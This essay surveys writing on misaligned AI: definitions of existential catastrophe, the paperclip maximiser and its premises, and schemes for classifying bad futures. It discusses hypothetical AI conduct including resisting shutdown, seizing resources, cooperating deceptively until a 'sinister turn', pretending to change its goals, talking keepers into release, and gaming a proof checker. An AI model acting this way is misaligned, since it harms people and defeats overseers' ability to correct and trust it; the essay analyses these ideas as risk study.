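# Futures shaped by misaligned AI: the standard examples and how the possible outcomes are divided

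## Outcomes, routes and what is at stake

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the writing about it describes what the world would look like if very capable systems pursued other goals. Nobody has seen this happen, so writers rely on a few examples, the best known being an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They also sort possible futures into classes such as extinction, dystopia and utopia, and how they define these classes affects how much seems to be at stake.

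People on different sides of these arguments often mean different things by the same words, so the vocabulary comes first.

### Four terms

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes such a system as one that tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society at large, depending on the context. A system can do exactly what its user wants and still act against its developer's intentions. It can also be misaligned without any malice. In one experiment cited in the report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

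A misaligned system is dangerous only if other conditions also hold. The report lists three conditions for a serious loss of human control: a system must have abilities that could undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the chance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that strong enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control.

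A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, so a machine that excels only at mathematics does not qualify. Large companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but Bostrom excluded them because he did not consider them intellects, and he noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious.

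Disempowerment happens when humans permanently lose the ability to steer the future, whether or not they survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and distinguishes two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

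*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduces its potential. A Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, Bostrom's own example, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. The definition covers intelligent life from Earth whatever its species. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) explains that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently preventing all such change might itself be one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) deliberately refers to humanity instead, and defines the catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The two definitions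 agree on most scenarios but differ on a world in which machines replace us and do well.

### Where the world ends up and how it gets there

An outcome is the lasting state the world ends up in, and a route is the sequence of events that leads there. Different routes can lead to the same outcome. One possible outcome is a universe with nothing of value in it, where there are no people and no successors whose lives matter, only machinery working towards some pointless end. A superintelligence might bring this about by seizing power over a weekend. Companies and governments might also bring it about over a century, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until no human could take any of them back.

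One route can also lead to several outcomes. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, they might kill everyone, perhaps because people could still interfere, or they might leave people alive on some part of the Earth with no say in anything beyond it. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue already allowed for this, listing a badly programmed superintelligence both among the ways humanity could go extinct and among the ways it could survive but realise very little of what was possible.

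Writers often conflate an outcome with the route to it, sometimes in the definition itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh objects that the damage from AI could accumulate gradually. Many smaller disruptions would weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed caused a collapse with no recovery. Even this decline may have a point of no return, and passing it could count as Ord's decisive event. But people living through the decline might not notice that point, and a definition that leads them to look for a dramatic event would not help them.

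"Loss of control" is a stage on a route to an outcome. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a risk that developers must assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The term does not specify what the systems then do, so the outcome remains open.

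How bad a future is depends on its outcome, while how to prevent it depends on the route that leads there. Testing whether a model deceives its developers is a sensible precaution against a sudden takeover, but it may do little to prevent a slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop such a loss. Some routes don't require misaligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, lists a takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence among the dangers. It also rejects the common view that the outcome depends only on alignment, with failure leading to permanent disempowerment and success solving every other problem.

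### Two yardsticks for the stakes

Writers measure what is at stake in two ways, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls person-affecting and impersonal. The person-affecting measure covers what happens to people alive now, while the impersonal measure covers every generation that might ever exist. In practice, the impersonal measure assesses the whole future of the reachable universe, which is the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle use.

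*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) works out the causal limits on what anyone here could observe or affect. Because space is expanding, about 95 per cent of the galaxies now visible are beyond any influence from Earth, which leaves some 20 billion within reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg) argues that a civilisation already spread among the stars could launch a settlement of the whole reachable region relatively easily.

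Estimates of how much life is at stake differ by many orders of magnitude. Roughly eight billion people are alive, and if each has about 40 years left, killing everyone would destroy some 320 billion years of life. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at any time, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe, Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life, and counting minds running on computers would raise it much further.

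Bostrom also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. By the person-affecting measure, the first war does nearly as much harm as the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second ends human history.

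The yardsticks can differ on which of two futures is better, as well as on how large a loss is. For example, in one future, everyone now alive and their descendants have long and comfortable lives, but something keeps humanity on Earth for ever. In the other, everyone dies next year, and a flourishing civilisation, perhaps of machines, takes our place and spreads beyond Earth.

| Future | People now living | Reachable universe over its whole future |
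|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives, Earthbound for ever | Nobody loses anything | About 10¹⁸ years of life |
| Everyone dies, a flourishing civilisation follows | Eight billion people lose about 40 years each | 10³⁴ years of life or more |

The Earthbound future is much better than its rival on the person-affecting yardstick. On the impersonal yardstick, it is worth about one part in 10¹⁶ as much, provided that the successors' lives are worth as much as ours, which is what much of the dispute is about. The definitions of catastrophe also disagree. Under Bostrom's definition, the Earthbound future is an existential catastrophe, although nobody in it dies early. The successor civilisation may not count as one, since it is also intelligent life from Earth, though Bostrom warns that intelligence alone does not make a successor valuable. Under Kasirzadeh's definition, the death of every human is a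 catastrophe whatever comes next. None of this would make it acceptable to kill eight billion people, because the yardsticks only rank states of the world and ethics involves more than that ranking.

Two of Bostrom's calculations show how much policy can depend on the standard used to judge outcomes. Bostrom (2026) uses a person-affecting standard. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, if all goes well, would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the system kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) instead uses an impersonal standard and concludes that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential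 risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of that length would lose less than one per cent of what they offer.

The 97 per cent comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, and it depends on the 1,400 years, so it should not be taken as a recommendation. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at one in three. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is often a few years, and longer if the danger starts very high and falls slowly. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

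The impersonal figures rest on assumptions that many people would reject. They assume that value adds up across lives, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. Under these assumptions, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Some readers will take this as a measure of how much the problem matters, and others as a sign that something is wrong with the premises.

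### Why the arguments run through imagined cases

No misaligned AI has caused an existential catastrophe, and if one had, nobody would be in a position to study it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to cope with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that they can't wait for an existential catastrophe to learn from, because the first one might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

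People in other fields imagine disasters too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with a US government programme asking insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a light south-westerly wind. No such bomb has gone off. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has thought of, those people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. An analyst who uses only past events misses the first two groups. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, where analysts can at least try to quantify them.

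AI risks are hard to quantify. An insurer pricing cover against the Atlanta bomb knows how caesium spreads and what the buildings cost. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios or comparing their importance.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, reports growing evidence that AI systems have the component abilities a loss of control would require, but it judges those abilities still insufficient to allow one. It cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as an example of frontier-level cyberattack skill, which it says researchers should monitor continuously.

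Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of such abilities and tendencies in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness of the evidence was that laboratory set-ups may not resemble real use. That weakness may be permanent for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape and resist recapture would risk letting it do so.

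Sceptics answer that the imagined cases are not grounded in the actual technology. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes one such objection to two speakers. By its account, they argue that extinction scenarios assume simple, predictable development, that real AI techniques do not produce sudden runaway self-improvement, and that claims without a basis in how AI works are magical thinking.

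How serious this objection is depends on what the example is used for. A single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have decent goals. But if a writer offers the same story as a forecast, every step needs support, and the sceptics are right to ask for it.

Bostrom suspected that people also have a "good-story bias", judging a future plausible when it resembles films and novels. Films seldom show humankind dying out suddenly, with no heroes and nothing coming after. He proposed correcting for this bias by raising one's confidence in dull scenarios and lowering it in dramatic ones.

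## The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, then does the same to everything else it can reach. People die because they might interfere, or because their bodies are raw material. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* opens with a line by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says in effect that such a machine has no feelings about people but has another use for their atoms. Paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir no feelings, whereas a goal like curing cancer would.

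There is also an exact definition. According to Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here tᵢ is the lifetime of the i-th paperclip, and the sum runs over the whole life of the universe. The machine takes the action with the highest expected U among those it has considered. The trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, so making more always raises U. The machine would also take gambles that few people would. It would give up a guaranteed 10²⁶ paperclips for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10³⁰ equally durable ones, because the gamble yields 10²⁷ on average.

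### Who thought of it

The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. The thread was about whether it would matter if humanity were doomed. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the example or present it as new.

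That summer, Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions paperclips twice, at a conference in Baden-Baden. He first uses them to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

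Yudkowsky's message came out several months before the conference, but people write conference papers months ahead, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, the example was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he remembered setting it out more fully. Nobody appears to have found it. The example soon became shorthand. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to another list apparently from early 2004, Yudkowsky mentions "making lots of paperclips" in passing and trusts readers to know what he means.

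### Two readings

Most people know the example as a story in which a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys far too literally. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a similar AI, which manages a factory and has the final goal of maximising paperclip production. The 2003 paper attributes the problem to a mistake in the design of the goal system, but doesn't specify what the programmers were trying to achieve.

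Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different scenario, in which people train an AI for some sensible purpose that has nothing to do with paperclips, and the training produces a goal that looks random from the outside. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making a tiny molecular structure shaped a little like a paperclip. Many writers now call this AI a squiggle maximiser to distinguish it from the factory version.

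The shapes are tiny because smaller ones use less matter. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram and contains about 10²² atoms. If an object of 10,000 atoms satisfied the goal equally well, a gram of matter would yield 10¹⁸ of them, and a system maximising only the number of objects would have no reason to make anything larger.

The readings differ in where the failure occurs. In the factory, the designers wrote down the wrong goal and the machine adopted it, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. With squiggles, the designers may have chosen a good training objective, but training produced a system that pursues something different. This is a failure of inner alignment, and a small example is the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual spot instead of to the coin. More careful wording would help the factory owner but would not prevent squiggles, because the difficulty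 there is getting any chosen goal into the machine at all.

It is hard to tell which reading came first. Yudkowsky's clarification came some fifteen years after the message, which fits either reading. The programmers in Bostrom's example could also have gone wrong in either way.

The distinction matters most for the common objection that any system clever enough to take over the world would understand what its owner meant, and would know that nobody wants the Earth turned into paperclips. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, when he suggested that we could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind our request, so that clumsy wording would matter less.

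The usual reply is that knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. People know that and still use contraception. A paperclip maximiser could likewise explain accurately what its designers had intended and still keep making paperclips.

This reply doesn't entirely rescue the factory story. If the machine's goal is to do what its owner means, taking the request too literally is an error, and greater intelligence should make such errors rarer. Its designers wouldn't have to foresee every loophole if they could instil the single goal of serving people's actual intentions, and Bostrom's proposal works only if they have already done so. The objection therefore seriously weakens the story of an obedient machine undone by a badly phrased order, but it has very little effect on the squiggle maximiser.

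### Could something so clever want something so stupid?

In 2016 Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument for dangerous AI he denied. The same question is a good test of the paperclip example, because the example is an argument that has several premises and depends on all of them.

Its first premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He notes some exceptions, including that a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

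Some philosophers hold that moral beliefs motivate by themselves, so that anyone who fully grasped that torture is wrong would be moved not to torture. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should discover them, and on this view it would lose interest in paperclips. Bostrom answers with a character invented by Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, if full rationality includes responding to moral truth, a machine might lack it and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Bostrom adds that a strong enough standing desire could outweigh whatever motivation moral beliefs supply.

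Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of Yudkowsky's formulation too full of jargon to judge. At this point, the example depends on little more than that concession. A machine with a worthless goal has to be possible, and it would take a strong theory of moral motivation to rule one out.

But the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that paperclip maximisers are likely or, as Bostrom says in a footnote, that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He separately claims that a simple goal, like calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build in than human-like values. That claim is much less obvious for large language models, which came later and learn from an enormous body of human writing.

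### Thirty-two paperclips

No factory owner wants infinitely many paperclips, so it is natural to suggest a limit. The machine could make 32 and stop.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine that maximises expected utility and has the goal of making 32 paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made them to specification. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and that after its first count the machine puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. Another round of checks would cut this to one in a billion. The gain in expected utility is less than a millionth, but checking again is still worthwhile if it has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do. The same reasoning applies to every later check, and to the extra computers and guards that would make each check more reliable.

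The weak point is the assumption that another check "costs it nothing". A machine with even a slight reason to avoid using resources would stop once the gain from another check fell below the penalty for the resources used. Resource use would have to be defined well, since a machine might find uses that the definition missed. The footnote shows that capping the number of paperclips doesn't by itself prevent the conquest of space, but it doesn't show that every limited goal leads to that outcome.

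A broader objection is that real systems don't maximise anything. A person, for example, has no master goal. Someone may want to finish a novel and see more of their children, and which they pursue depends on the time of day. Bostrom accepted this about humans, describing our competing drives and ideals as a "complicated evolved mental ecology" that may contain no top goal. He confined part of his argument to machines with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified top goal. He also recommended building superintelligences that way, so that a friendly goal would not change. Developers instead train large networks on many kinds of task and don't write a top goal into them.

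Defenders of the example often reply that a capable agent would remove its own inconsistencies, because they lead to losses. Take an agent that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It has then spent £1.20 to win exactly £1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But Bostrom himself doubts that this gives agents a general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that seldom meets clever bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses very little.

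A better reply is that an agent balancing a thousand goals, none of which involves people, would also be dangerous, because it would still have uses for the Earth. Having a single goal makes the example easy to follow and calculate with, but the danger depends on whether human welfare is among the system's goals, in a form we would recognise and with enough weight to survive trade-offs with the others.

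### The same means for different ends

The third premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains how such a harmless goal could lead to everyone's death. In Bostrom's version, certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people can lack even when they act for a purpose, as most do when they file a tax return.

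The example depends largely on the machine's drive to acquire resources. Bostrom argues that even a machine with no interest in social status would have reason to gather far more than a modest supply. Once a civilisation can build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch can start the settlement of a large part of the universe, and acquiring more matter then takes almost no further effort. Even a machine that cared only about what happened on one planet could use the rest of the cosmos for computers to plan that planet's affairs and for defences around it.

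How far this applies to a system depends heavily on its circumstances, as Bostrom acknowledges. Agents that can't travel through space easily may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it takes. Latecomers may find that rivals already own everything. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. The argument for self-preservation also depends on the system having a goal that extends into the future. A system that cared only about answering the current question well would have no such reason to keep existing afterwards.

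Many useful jobs do extend into the future, though. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's switched off. Russell and colleagues have also argued that a machine would still have a reason to let its owner switch it off if it is unsure what the owner wants and treats the owner's decision as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

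Under the convergence thesis, a paperclip maximiser's best strategy depends on how powerful it is. One with the power of a medium-sized company would do best to buy its wire, pay its bills and keep its customers happy. Bostrom warns that this good conduct would last only while it served the machine's goal. If the machine could make more paperclips by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This is a fair warning about any system that cooperates only as a means to an end. The thesis is also hard to test, because on this account a weak maximiser and a sincerely helpful machine may behave identically for years.

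### Why the machine doesn't come to its senses

People sometimes wonder why they have spent years on something pointless. The fourth premise is that a paperclip maximiser would not question its goal in this way, or at least would not act on its doubts.

Bostrom argues that you judge a change to your goals, like any other choice, by the goals you have now. If your top goal is X, and turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you won't do it. He first used this argument to reach a reassuring conclusion, that a superintelligence with a friendly goal could be relied on not to rid itself of its friendliness, because someone who wants to become your enemy isn't really your friend.

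Humans break this rule. A couple may decide to have a child knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, although neither is fond of children now. Bostrom uses this example and suggests that the couple may already have had a deeper goal, such as becoming people who care for someone. He also lists circumstances in which even a calculating agent would change its final goals. It might have a goal about what kind of agent to be, part of its goal might take up more memory than it is worth, or other agents might treat it differently depending on what it wants.

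A paperclip maximiser could end up with more paperclips by changing its own goals. In one hypothetical case, the programmers will switch the machine off unless they trust it, and it has a 5 per cent chance of escaping first. It can promise to share the universe with them, but they have no reason to believe a promise it could break once it was safe. If it could rewrite its goals to give human wishes equal weight with paperclips, and let the programmers verify the change, it might secure half of the universe for paperclips with near certainty. By its original goal, that is about ten times better than trying to escape.

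So a pure paperclip goal can itself give an agent reasons to abandon it. But the deal works only if the programmers can reliably inspect the machine's goals. If they can't, the machine can get the same benefit by pretending to have changed, without giving up any paperclips. The premise is true as a strong tendency in agents that plan ahead and know what their goals are, which is a weaker claim than Bostrom's two-line version suggests.

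### Enough power to do it

The earlier premises could all be true of a machine confined to one warehouse. The last premise is that the maximiser becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rivals, since it would plan better than any human and could quickly develop technologies that nobody else had. He also thought the final step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. Isolating the machine might not help, because even if it could communicate only by text, it might persuade its keepers to let it out.

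The economist Robin Hanson disputed this with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts that later became a book. They argued over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many improvements by different teams, who would trade with one another and copy what worked, so that no single project would leave the rest of the economy behind. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve its own ability to make improvements could pull ahead faster than anyone could copy it.

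If Hanson is right, a lone paperclip maximiser would face police and competitors. The premise he disputes is the one that depends most on facts about technology and economics and least on philosophy, and it is the easiest to doubt. Rejecting it rules out the story in which one machine with one goal determines the future, but it doesn't make misaligned AI safe, since several systems might cooperate or people might gradually hand over power.

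### Older machines with better goals

Before paperclips, the standard examples used mathematics. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a program designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In his 2002 catalogue of existential risks, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked.

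Yudkowsky's example of molecular smiley faces came from a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that the result should become the basis of their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a superintelligence might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection silly, because a machine that powerful could obviously tell a person from a picture. It could, but knowing the difference would not necessarily make it care about the difference. Photographs of smiling people are examples of both happiness and a certain arrangement of curves. Training on them may reward both equally and leave open which one the system ends up valuing.

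In the email exchange that Hibbard continued in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky maintained that this difficulty affects learning from labelled examples and rewards in general. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated any general problem. Both had a point, because an ambiguity in one set of training examples shows that learning can go wrong in this way, but gives little indication of how often it does or whether more varied examples would fix it.

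| Example | What the machine pursues | What causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky's prover | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The means: it seizes resources to compute with |
| Bostrom's calculator | The answer to a mathematical problem | The means: it uses up the solar system |
| Paperclip factory | As many paperclips as possible | The means, and a goal that its designers chose badly |
| Smiley faces | Something that smiles had in common in training | A goal learned from a misleading sign of happiness |
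| Squiggles | An arbitrary product of training | A goal that nobody chose |

The mathematical examples are in one respect more troubling than the paperclips, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having. The request is right about what people want from mathematics but omits everything else they want. These examples also have an end, since the machine could stop once it had its proof, unless it kept checking its work like the machine asked to make 32 paperclips.

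### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Minsky's task has now been completed, and the planet was not destroyed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

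This shows that the outcome in Minsky's example doesn't follow every time someone sets a capable AI to work on the problem. The proof didn't require all of Earth's computers, though Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing it did require, as Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, so the AI did not work alone on a single order.

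The example still works as a thought experiment. Minsky's machine puts the proof above everything else, finds its computers inadequate, and can take more computers. Nothing suggests that Claude met all of these conditions, so its good behaviour can't show what a machine that met them would do.

An earlier attempt came closer to Minsky's set-up. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a member of staff told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but by Anthropic's account it improved a related result, raising the proportion of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. That is some evidence that this system was not single-minded about finding a proof. It is weak evidence about more powerful systems, because a system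 that can't seize the world's computers has little reason to try.

Checking the November proof raised a smaller version of the old worry. An AI whose real goal was to satisfy the checking program rather than prove the theorem might look for a bug in the program. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people had begun to wonder about this as AI-written proofs grew longer. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, calls the concern theoretical and has not seen an AI agent try it without being asked to. The Lean community still took precautions. It ran several independent checkers, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result, and it ran them on an inert copy of the proof that no malicious code could affect. The only practical way to pass those checks was to prove the theorem, but a factory owner who wants a sensible number of paperclips has no comparable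 test.

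## How the possible futures have been divided

A paperclip maximiser kills everyone alive and fills the reachable universe with worthless things. Another misaligned AI might cause only one of these losses. The main schemes for classifying possible futures differ on which loss counts.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 catalogue sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Two of them, bangs and whimpers, are named after T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The four classes rely on the idea of posthumanity, a society that humanity might one day become, whose members would live much longer and have much greater mental and physical powers than we do.

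- In a **bang**, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or deliberate destruction.
- In a **crunch**, human life goes on in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

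A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress permanently would cause a crunch, and Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. In one of Bostrom's shrieks, an upload (a human mind copied from a brain into a computer) keeps making itself more intelligent until it surpasses everyone else, then arranges the world to suit itself.

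In the whimper, software minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would run far faster than among people. Minds that spent resources on play, or on anything else that brought no return, would grow more slowly than minds that spent everything on growth. If property rights were perfectly enforced, the playful minds would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Without such rights, they would eventually die out, and the surviving minds might not be conscious. Bostrom suggests that the only way to prevent this may be a single highest authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, that could tax the minds that did nothing but grow.

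Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence twice, as the fourth of eleven bangs, which are in rough order of probability, and as the second of the shrieks. The double entry comes from defining a bang as the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence built on Earth is intelligent and comes from Earth, so strictly its takeover can't be a bang as long as it keeps running, even if every human has died. The entry under bangs makes sense only if the life in question is humankind, and Bostrom does write there that the machine's goals "lead it to annihilate humankind". The entry under shrieks makes sense only if the machine itself counts as a poor form of posthumanity.

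A footnote supports this reading. In it, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that keeps people alive but holds them back for ever. He says the outcome would be a shriek unless the superintelligence were too limited to count as posthumanity itself. (Bostrom calls the alternative a "whimper", but the footnote is in the section on crunches and describes a crunch.) So the same treatment of the same people can fall into different classes depending on how capable the superintelligence is.

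A paperclip maximiser is an odd kind of posthumanity, because it is hard to see how people could become one. Which futures count as shrieks also depends on what is desirable, as Bostrom admits. If a good future must include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a splendid posthuman world 80 years from now would be a shriek, unless medicine or cryonics had saved those people.

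The scheme also mixes outcomes with the routes to them. Bostrom classes the destruction of a future galactic civilisation by hostile aliens as a whimper, because conquering so large a territory would take a long time. If the same aliens destroyed a civilisation confined to one planet, that would presumably be a bang, even though the lasting state of the world would be much the same.

### Sorting by technology

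In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorted all possible futures, good and bad, into four families by how technological capability develops over time. These are human extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle; a plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level; and posthumanity, in which technology advances far enough to change the human condition radically. A world counts as posthuman if it has any one of several features, such as a population of more than a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering that has become rare.

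Bostrom doubted that the two middle families could last. Endlessly repeated collapse would need a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation despite its precautions but never kills everyone. A permanent plateau would need something that stops technological progress everywhere for tens of thousands of years or longer. A global system of surveillance or mind control might do this, but it might also change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman. On this account, nearly all long futures end in extinction or posthumanity.

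The scheme is therefore of little use for judging how good a future is. A world of a trillion people would count as posthuman whether they were happy or wretched. The scheme's best contribution is to distinguish two ways a species can go extinct. It can turn into something else, or it can die out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". Misaligned AI can produce a case that fits neither description. If machines killed everyone and then flourished, people would not have turned into the machines, but the machines would arguably be a meaningful replacement.

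### Wasted maturity

Bostrom's 2013 revision combines the two approaches. It sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | Does humanity reach maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives, but collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering |
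| Flawed realisation | Yes | The way it gets there is "dismally and irremediably flawed" |
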